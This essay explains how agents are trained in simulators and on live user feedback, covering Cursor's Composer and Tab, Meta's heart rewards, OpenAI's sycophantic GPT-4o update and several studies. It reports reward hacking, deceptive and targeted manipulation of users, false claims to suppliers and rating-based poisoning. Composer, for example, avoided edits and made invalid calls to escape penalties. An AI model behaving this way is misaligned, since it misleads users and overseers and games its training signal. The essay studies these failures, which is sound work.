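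The first of those errors is probably exaggerated. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were merely hard. Chance in the sorting can't easily explain the second error, because it would tend to pull those tasks back towards the simulated average for all retail tasks, which was about 68%.

The agent's success rate also varied by user group. It was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A shop that relied on simulated customers would miss much of this difference. Success also depended on which model played the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, success on the full set of 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to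 75.9%.

The participants in both studies were paid or recruited to play a role, and had no real leaking bottle and no money at stake. Both studies tested finished agents rather than training new ones. Training could widen the gap between simulation and real use, because it rewards whatever works on simulated customers, even if it doesn't work on real ones.

### Agents that recognise a copy

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell whether it is running in a fake environment or a real one, and that "it has different behaviors during RL than in production". He said it tries tricks in the fake environment that earn a better reward. He gave no figures or examples, so the interview doesn't establish how common this is.

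Ordinary reinforcement learning could make an agent behave differently in simulation than in real use, without any deliberate deception. Suppose every order number in a simulated shop begins with 000, and a bug in the grader gives full marks whenever the agent refunds an item twice. Training will make the agent more likely to refund twice when it sees such numbers. Real order numbers look different, so the agent may refund only once in the real shop. Its training score would then reflect double refunds that real customers never get, and would be a poor measure of how it handles real refunds.

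Cassano's answer is to imitate a user's computer as closely as possible. But developers also have to fix the bug in the grader. If the simulated order numbers looked real, the agent couldn't tell the simulated shop from the real one, and might start refunding real customers twice.

### Repairs that stay inside simulation

**Training in the production harness** reduces the software mismatch between training and real use. A harness is the program around the model that assembles its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Two harnesses may both offer a search tool but format results or report errors differently, and a model trained in one can make mistakes in the other. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness that its customers use, with equivalent tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching code and the web. The training tasks reflected the most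 common uses of the product, and later stages included more of the difficult ones.

The company also had to write down preferences that real programmers would express themselves. It added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model sometimes began to put long reasoning into code comments or to do everything through the command line. The developers watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

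Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, well above earlier Composer models. It scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Because its training also included a new base model and extra pretraining on code, these scores don't isolate the effect of the shared harness.

**Rebuilding tasks from usage logs** avoids simulated requests that no real customer makes. The shop takes an old conversation, restores the database to its state at that moment, and lets the agent try the request again. CursorBench does this for testing. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes a related idea in Google's Dream-RSI, which works with agents that search for solutions to hard problems. Dream-RSI records the choices in an earlier search and their outcomes, then tests new search strategies against that record without running the agent again. Its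 records come from the agents' own research, so it doesn't measure what customer logs would add. Even in a rebuilt task, someone or something has to invent the customer's reply when the agent gives a new answer.

**Learned environment models** are meant to fill that gap. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DreamGym, in which a language model predicts how the environment will respond to each action. They trained the model on recorded attempts from public benchmarks. For each recorded step, another model first explained why the action led to that result, and the environment model learned to produce both the explanation and the result.

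During the agent's training, the environment model receives the task, the history so far, the agent's latest action and a few similar cases from a store of past attempts. It reasons about the likely consequence, then writes the next situation and the reward. For a shopping site, it writes a plain list of items and buttons, which takes less data to learn than producing a full web page. The store starts with real records and grows as the agent practises. The model also invents variations on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since the agent learns most from these under group comparison.

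On WebArena, the set of imitation websites, Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym outperformed all the methods they compared it with by more than 30%. Where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but resource-intensive, an agent trained only on DreamGym's predictions matched agents trained in the original environment with GRPO and PPO. Agents that trained in DreamGym before moving to the original environment did over 40% better than agents trained there from scratch, with less than 10% of the interactions.

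Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs varied and informative experience more than perfect realism. That is plausible for web pages, where clicking "add to basket" has much the same effect every time. But their "real" environments are research benchmarks, and the results don't show that a model can predict an annoyed customer's reactions equally well. Such a model can learn only from the reactions in its records, and somebody still has to check its predictions against how people actually react.

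In the most direct attempt so far to repair a simulated user, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions of one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reflect what they had learned about people, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its index worsened from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error in predicting the agent's success rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They stress that this was one small experiment. They also suggest training simulators on a separate set of human conversations, which would have to be collected first.

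### Whether live updates are needed

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the case against his own view. If the general skills from simulated training carry over, a model can learn the details of a particular job while doing it. New employees often need six months to become useful, and a model could perhaps hold the equivalent of those six months in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) without changing its weights. Its slow learning in training would matter little, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

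A long context takes a lot of memory, however. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, or about 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, although newer designs compress this. Models may also fail to use the information in their context. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, researchers at Meta found that agents on long tasks break rules they had noted earlier and repeat commands that have already failed, even with access to a longer history. The researchers added a second agent that reminds the first of relevant facts. This improved scores on two benchmarks without changing the first agent's weights, which suggests that frozen models can do better on long tasks, but that a longer context alone isn't enough.

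Patel believes that the most valuable information appears only in deployment: what is going on inside the organisations that use a model, what they want from it, and which mistakes it makes there. But he concedes that current methods need enormous amounts of data to train this knowledge into a model's weights. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, uses over 400 million requests a day to learn only which edits programmers accept. A shop with 300 refund requests a day has too few to teach a model the shop's own habits that way. One remedy he suggests is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its recent work and practises in them.

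The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Patel's argument shows that developers should collect information from deployment, but not that they should train a model through live interactions with customers. The shop can put its old conversations into the model's context window or use them to build a better simulator. Neither use can show how customers will react to something new, so live training has an advantage there.

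An experiment could separate these possibilities. The shop would take three copies of one checkpoint and assign customers to them at random for six months:

- The first copy keeps its weights and has the shop's accumulated records in its context.
- The second trains every week in a simulator that developers rebuild from those records.
- The third updates its weights directly on its conversations with customers.

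All three copies would get equal computing power, and the shop would judge them on new requests. If the first copy did as well as the third, broad simulated training and long context would be enough for this job. If the third did better than the other two and kept its lead, the argument for live updates would be much stronger. If the second did best, that would mean information from deployment matters but the agent can learn from it offline.

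Existing results don't settle the matter. The research agents, whose weights were fixed, worked faster when they kept their files and notes. This mildly favours the first copy, but their final results didn't consistently improve. The sequence training by Froger and colleagues suggests that agents can learn to work without resets inside a simulator, but neither result involved customers.

### A test for leaving the simulator

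Before training on customers, a developer should be able to name an error that better simulation can't cheaply remove. To find it, the shop can keep one checkpoint fixed and replace the parts of the simulator one at a time. The figures here are invented:

| Change to the setup | Success rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 80% | – |
| Logged requests replace invented ones | 75% | 5 points |
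| Orders and notes carry over between tasks | 73% | 2 points |
| Recruited people replace the simulated customer | 63% | 10 points |
| Real customers and live systems replace the rest | 60% | 3 points |

The first three rows need only computing time, so the shop can run thousands of conversations and measure small drops precisely. The other two need people. With 400 conversations, a success rate near 63% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the 10-point drop is real, but the last 3 points could be chance. The order of the changes can also affect the size of each drop, so it would help to try more than one order if the shop has time.

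In this example, the shop can recover the first 7 points by training on logged requests in an environment that doesn't reset. To recover the next 10, it should read the failures to find the cause. If most occur because real customers leave out their order numbers, the simulated customer can leave them out too. If the cause is less obvious, the shop can use half of its human conversations to improve the simulated customer and keep the other half to check the result.

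Suppose 6 of those 10 points remain after that, mostly because customers give up when the agent offers a replacement, and no one can predict which wording will keep them in the conversation. The missing information is then how customers react, which the agent can learn through live training. If the 6 points come instead from a payment service that keeps failing, the shop should repair the service.

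## Choosing a reward from what users do

A shop that trains its refund agent on real customers has no predefined correct result to check against. It has to compute the reward from what customers do, although every signal they give is incomplete.

### Seven signals compared

| Signal | How often it appears | Delay | What skews it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Rarely | Seconds to minutes | People with strong opinions rate more | Errors the user hasn't noticed |
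| Acceptance of a suggestion | Whenever the product shows one | Seconds | Users readily accept obvious suggestions | Whether the suggestion proves useful |
| Edits that survive | After most edits | Minutes to days | Users in a hurry keep flawed work | Faults in work nobody rereads |
| Repeated requests | Often, in long conversations | One message | Patient users repeat themselves, others leave | Whether the agent or the user caused the confusion |
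| Written corrections | Sometimes | One message | Only users who spot a mistake can correct it | Mistakes the user can't recognise |
| Completed purchases or resolved cases | At most once per case | Minutes to weeks | Price and stock affect the result too | Regret, and pressure from the agent |
| Complaints | Rarely | Hours to weeks | Complaining takes time and confidence | Customers who leave without a word |

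Training on a rare signal requires a very large number of users. If one customer in a thousand rates a conversation, a shop with 300 requests a day gets about two ratings a week.

Quick feedback tends to cover small pieces of work. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor's agent Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for longer, but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

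### Who stays silent

*From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that pleased and displeased users click a feedback button more often than users with no strong opinion. Asking everyone directly gets answers from some of the users with no strong opinion but annoys some people, so neither method gives a representative sample.

Suppose the shop surveys 1,000 customers after their refund requests. Of these, 800 are first-time buyers, 60% of whom are satisfied, and 200 are regulars, 90% of whom are satisfied, so overall satisfaction is 66%. If 5% of the first-time buyers and 40% of the regulars answer, the shop gets 40 answers from first-time buyers and 80 from regulars, and 80% of the answers are favourable. An agent trained on these answers would learn mainly what regulars like.

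*USM* (2024), a paper on video recommendations, corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the probability that the user would give one. A first-time buyer's answer then counts 1/0.05 = 20 times and a regular's counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, which brings the average back to 66%. The system predicts each user's probability of answering from data about them. One of the most useful predictors is the number of surveys they have already submitted.

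Weighting works only if the first-time buyers who answer resemble those who don't. If the angriest buyers close the page without answering, weighting can't recover their opinions. Gazi and colleagues note that people may remove a health app if it delivers its prompts badly. When unhappy customers leave a shop in the same way, its average rating can rise even though the agent hasn't improved.

### Feedback in follow-up messages

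Customers who never click a rating may still give feedback in their messages, such as "no, the other bottle". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 109 conversations from two public collections of chats with language models. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction, and praise was rare.

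Rewarding praise was also risky, because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users were praising the model for going along with harmful requests. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had labelled, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. When Liu and colleagues used the content of users' complaints to produce better answers for training, results improved on a set of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

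*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that corrections are more useful than such results suggest. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback from real users and had two models revise each one, with and without the feedback. The larger model fixed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without.

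A language model judge then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the complaint, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A shop that uses a language model as its grader could therefore punish the agent for doing what the customer asked.

These figures are approximate, because a language model also decided which complaints were fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. They agreed much better in a controlled version, where the researchers planted errors in good answers. Feedback also raised the share of errors fixed in that version, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

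A correction may also suit only the person who made it. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 48% of the feedback as feedback that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If one customer prefers store credit to money, the shop shouldn't train its agent to give it to everyone.

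### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, gets a clear reaction to almost every suggestion it shows. Jain explains its reward with a simple case. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

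0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will otherwise show nothing.

The same method works for any threshold t between 0 and 1. If acceptance earns 1 − t and rejection earns −t, the expected reward is

(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t

More generally, if an accepted suggestion earns a reward of a and a rejected one earns −c, showing the suggestion has a positive expected reward when the probability of acceptance, p, is greater than c/(a + c). This threshold depends only on the ratio of a to c, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give a threshold of 25%. The refund agent could use this rule to decide when to offer a replacement. If an unwanted offer does nine times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the agent should make the offer only when the customer is more than 90% likely to accept.

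Another approach is to filter suggestions with a second model. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Copilot used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and the user's reaction to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself, to use what Tab had already learned about code.

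Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code where Tab could suggest more. If size didn't count, a closing bracket would get the same reward as a whole function. Tab also has to explore by showing some doubtful suggestions, because it gets no user reactions to learn from when it shows nothing.

In September 2025, Jain reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain was fewer interruptions.

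For example, suppose programmers accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 25 and reject about 54. Rejections would fall by 28%, although the true figure depends on the original acceptance rate, which Jain doesn't give.

RLinf's open-source version of this method adds no evidence from users, because the team had too few of them and used a language model to score the completions instead. The demonstration does show that someone has to define what counts as rejection. It treats a suggestion as rejected after ten seconds, even if the programmer is still reading it.

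### Learning from what users keep

A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so it helps to check which code remains. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after live training, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

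*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes using the code that remains after users edit a suggestion to train the completion model for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. Suppose the model suggests a line that rounds refunds down to whole dollars, and the programmer changes it to keep the cents. Her version is then treated as the correct answer. Tab's reward would record only whether she accepted the suggestion.

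To find her version, the software records the text just before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion, then tracks the code that appears between them. Once she edits the surrounding text or moves to another file, the software treats the code between them as final. A language model trims this code to the next logical piece, and further checks remove invalid code, passwords and unclear cases. Some training samples have an empty answer, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 samples in total, one empty sample for every ten others worked best.

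Echo needs no reward because it uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer. Its main experiments count as logged training because they used a fixed set of 50,000 samples, although the team tested the resulting models on live users.

The acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months as the team refined its method. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with Echo. These figures come from real use, but Dong, Liang and colleagues don't describe randomly assigning users, so changes in the users or the product may have contributed. Two of their broader claims have less support. Their tests of whether more data keeps helping were all offline and on Python code, and they haven't yet tried the method on agents that take many steps.

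Inside the company, the share of users' code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative gain of 9%, compared with 39% for the acceptance rate. The difference could be because the new model made fewer or shorter suggestions, much as Tab did.

Dong, Liang and colleagues also recognise that a user's final code may be a compromise. If a programmer with a deadline leaves in a crude workaround, the model may learn to suggest it to other users.

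### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

When ratings are rare, a developer can train a model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users of Meta's AI chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to whether new users stayed. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts may not cause people to stay, since cheerful people could both give more hearts and come back more often.

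The researchers trained a reward model on a million past responses, along with the conversation before each one, to estimate the probability of a heart. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example, including excellent answers that nobody reacted to. To provide enough positive examples, they raised the share of responses with hearts in the data to 10%. Given one response with a heart and one without, the reward model scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

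Meta then trained three new versions on stored prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Users saw none of these responses. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta then tested the finished versions with live users, on at least a million prompts each.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
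|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, but even the larger increase is only 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent but one user can give many hearts.

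The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This was a form of reward hacking, which arose because users often give hearts to farewells. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the reward model only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

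### Ranking three outcomes of one refund request

A refund agent trained only on customer satisfaction would have a strong incentive to give money away. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) includes a simulated service agent with a memory of past cases. In those cases, refunds average 98 out of 100 for satisfaction, while other actions average between 15 and 45. One simulated customer rates a refund 99 and remarks that they hadn't asked for it.

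Some companies use resolved cases as the reward instead. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trains the model behind its support agent, Fin, by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. According to Fin's website, the training data comes from past conversations, so this is logged training. Intercom says that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight with the new model, but this is a single example that Intercom chose. Using resolutions as a reward also requires a rule for cases where the customer stops replying. If these all count as resolved, the agent gets the same reward for frustrating a customer until she gives up as it does for helping her.

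Neither measure covers everyone the agent can affect. Suppose a customer says that she dropped her $54.04 bottle and now it leaks. The shop's rules allow a refund for accidental damage only if the supplier agrees to pay. The agent could respond in three ways:

- It could make an unauthorised refund immediately, at the shop's expense.
- It could honestly refuse, explain the rule and offer to sell her a new lid for $6.
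- It could make a false claim to the supplier that two bottles arrived faulty, obtain an $80 credit, and use part of it to refund her two days later.

The table shows how five possible rewards would score these outcomes, using invented figures:

| Reward | Unauthorised refund | Honest refusal | False claim | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating out of 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Unauthorised refund |
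| No complaint within a week | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unauthorised refund and false claim |
| Shop's records follow its rules | 0 | 1 | 1 | Honest refusal and false claim |
| Shop's gain or loss | −$54.04 | $0 | +$25.96 | False claim |
| Supplier's gain or loss | $0 | $0 | −$80 | Unauthorised refund and honest refusal |

The false claim passes the records check because the shop's records show a supplier credit, as the rules require. The honest refusal is the right outcome, but no weighted combination of the first four rewards will put it first, because the false claim scores at least as high on every one of them. A reward that combines the customer's interests with the shop's can therefore teach the agent to pass the cost to the supplier.

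The supplier doesn't rate conversations and may not discover the false claim for weeks. But the shop can check the agent's email immediately by comparing each statement with what the customer wrote. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) takes a related approach, training a support agent with rewards for individual claims, based on replies from human staff who are sometimes wrong.

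Its eight-day live A/B test doesn't show how well such rewards would protect a supplier. The agent answered questions about referral programmes and couldn't take actions such as issuing refunds. The test also covered the whole system, not just the training. The check for false statements didn't cover assumptions inside clarifying questions. A check with the same gap could miss a false claim in an email that asked, "When can you credit us for the two faulty bottles?"

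Even if the shop detects a false claim, subtracting points for it may not be enough, because a large credit could outweigh the penalty. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter way to combine rewards, which they haven't yet tested, that uses the predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The shop could likewise count the customer's rating only if the agent followed the rules and told third parties the truth, and give every other attempt the lowest possible score. The unauthorised refund and the false claim would then both fail, and the honest refusal would rank first despite its rating of 2. Ratings could still teach the agent how to refuse well, for example if customers give a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal that offers a lid a 2.

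## How models exploit users' reactions

Meta's chatbot learned to say unwanted goodbyes from users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart.

Any reward based on users' reactions risks teaching an agent to mislead them. Training makes an action more likely if that action earned more reward than the alternatives, whatever the reason. Suppose the payment service fails during some refund requests. Customers who are told about the failure give the agent an average rating of 2 out of 5. Those who are told that the money is on its way give it a 5, because they won't discover the truth for several days. If the agent sometimes gives the false answer by chance, training will make that answer more common, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone.

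It helps to split the measured reaction, R, into two parts:

R = B + E

A user's reaction depends partly on how much the agent helped her and partly on other things, such as flattery or a false promise. Training on these reactions improves them by whichever route is easier. An agent that already handles most refunds well has little room to help users more, so any further improvement in their reactions is more likely to come from things like flattery or false promises.

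### Two shortcuts that Composer learned

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in the live training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Both came from gaps in how Cursor turned editor events into a reward.

Some of Composer's tool calls are invalid, so the software can't carry them out. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never earn a negative reward.

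Training can encourage an action that developers removed from the data, probably because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. Suppose that on a hard task Composer makes a valid call 95% of the time and a broken one 5% of the time. Most of the valid calls end in failure, so each update makes them less likely, and the share of broken calls grows even though no update rewards them. On easy tasks, the valid calls succeed, so the share of broken calls shrinks. Feng's simulated agent, which made slow calls until its time ran out, benefited from the same kind of gap in the training data.

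Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they first noticed the problem.

The second case involved Composer's edits, which determine part of its reward. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. To see why, suppose an edit that the programmer keeps earns 1, an edit she undoes earns −1, and a question earns 0. If p is the probability that she keeps the edit, its expected reward is

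p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so asking a question then earns a higher reward. Tab's reward has the same structure and works well, because a programmer loses little when Tab suggests nothing. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug still needs the fix if Composer asks a question instead.

Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Without a change, its rate of editing would have dropped steeply. They caught this by monitoring that rate, and changed the reward to stabilise it. They don't publish the new formula, but one simple option would be to subtract a penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.4 in the example above, Composer would do better to edit whenever p was above 0.3.

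### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with people or praise them regardless of the facts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

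OpenAI trained the April update on collected feedback rather than in a continuous live loop. It trained the model by scoring its responses to prompts with several reward signals, and the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI then released the finished model as one of a handful of major updates in a year, whereas Cursor can replace Composer several times a day.

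OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a model's reward can together train it to flatter users, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.30 points. Adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that favours flattery by 0.20 would still leave the honest answer ahead. So would making only a second change, which favours flattery by 0.15. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training will push the model towards it. A developer who tests each change separately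 won't see this.

OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to stop it. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small A/B test liked it. Their approval was weak evidence. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns, and training had just raised the thumbs ratings, so a good result couldn't show whether the model had become more useful or more flattering.

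Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users later regret what the model encouraged them to do, but not when they go on enjoying the flattery.

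### Learning which users to mislead

A few months before that update, a simulated experiment had produced worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model for the next round using KTO, a method that learns from single good or bad examples instead of comparisons.

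The simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for help with a booking or advice on a risky choice, or raised political questions. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, but the researchers generated about 128,000 different starting points. At first, every user could be won over by harmful answers, and the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds.

In a case similar to the refund example, a booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

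The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful habits, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and give everyone else sound advice. It told the two groups apart by users' background information, which in the main version hinted that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to do this when the researchers left out those hints and the groups differed in other ways.

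Averages can hide this almost completely. Suppose sound advice earns 0.5 from ordinary users and −0.5 from susceptible ones, and harmful encouragement earns 1 from susceptible users. Giving everyone sound advice earns, on average,

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × (−0.5) = 0.48

Encouraging only the susceptible users earns

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

Training will favour the second approach. A developer watching the average would see a rise of 0.03 and might welcome it.

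When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests did not reveal the problem. Reading the model's written reasoning helped little more, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In the conversations about personal problems this did little, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
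- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was best throughout. In the booking case, the model stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows that training can find a small group of susceptible users if one exists. It can't show how many real people would reward such answers, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

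*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later took the question to sales, elections and social media. El and Zou trained two small open models to write product descriptions, campaign statements and posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the version most readers preferred. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on five kinds of harmful content. Across the two models and two training methods, harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

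The percentage increases sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. In the largest increase, 189%, the share of one model's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training.

El and Zou also showed real people 925 pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained model's description in 56% of cases. The share of that model's descriptions containing misrepresentation had risen from 2.3% to 2.6%. So few were misleading that the preference must mostly reflect other changes in the writing. But if the extra misrepresentation put people off at all, the effect was too small to cancel the gain, and training on their choices would have kept pushing the model in the same direction.

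### False ratings

Users can also give false feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied how much one user could change a model for everyone, using only the chat window and rating buttons. They trained small open models on a mix of this user's ratings and normal feedback, then checked whether the models repeated false claims or wrote insecure code.

With 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, a model picked a false statement about an imaginary animal in a multiple-choice test as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. Even among 10,000 normal ratings, 100 malicious ones raised the rate at which the model chose false financial news from 34% before training to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all move the model in the same direction, while normal ratings are about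 other things and don't counteract them.

The effect was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. In most of these tests, their answers reverted to their earlier knowledge. When half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. Code was an exception. After just 200 malicious ratings, an insecure pattern appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. Strengthening a habit a model already has seems to be easier than teaching it a new falsehood. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in either case, so a developer who ran only such tests would miss both problems.

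Commercial developers may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues couldn't examine. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a proof that seems to conflict with their findings, showing that misleading a model through a fixed set of preferences may require many false ones. The explanation may be that changing a model's answers on one narrow subject is easier than redirecting its behaviour as a whole.

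Several defences try to work out whom to believe. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust value for each rater along with the reward. A positive value means that the rater's preferences count as given, a value near zero means that they hardly count, and a negative value reverses them, so that even a hostile rater provides information. This works only if most raters are reliable. If w is a rater's trust value and r is the reward for a response, then

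w · r = (−w) · (−r)

Reversing every trust value and every reward therefore fits the ratings equally well, so no one can tell from the data which group is honest. The shop would also have too few ratings to judge a customer who returns one bottle a year.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to reduce what raters gain by misreporting their preferences to pull the model towards their own views, without paying them to be honest. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies how well a training process withstands an attacker who adapts during training. Its test on reward learning used a public set of helpfulness ratings and a reward model that was just a weighted sum of text features, so it is far from certifying the training of a whole agent.

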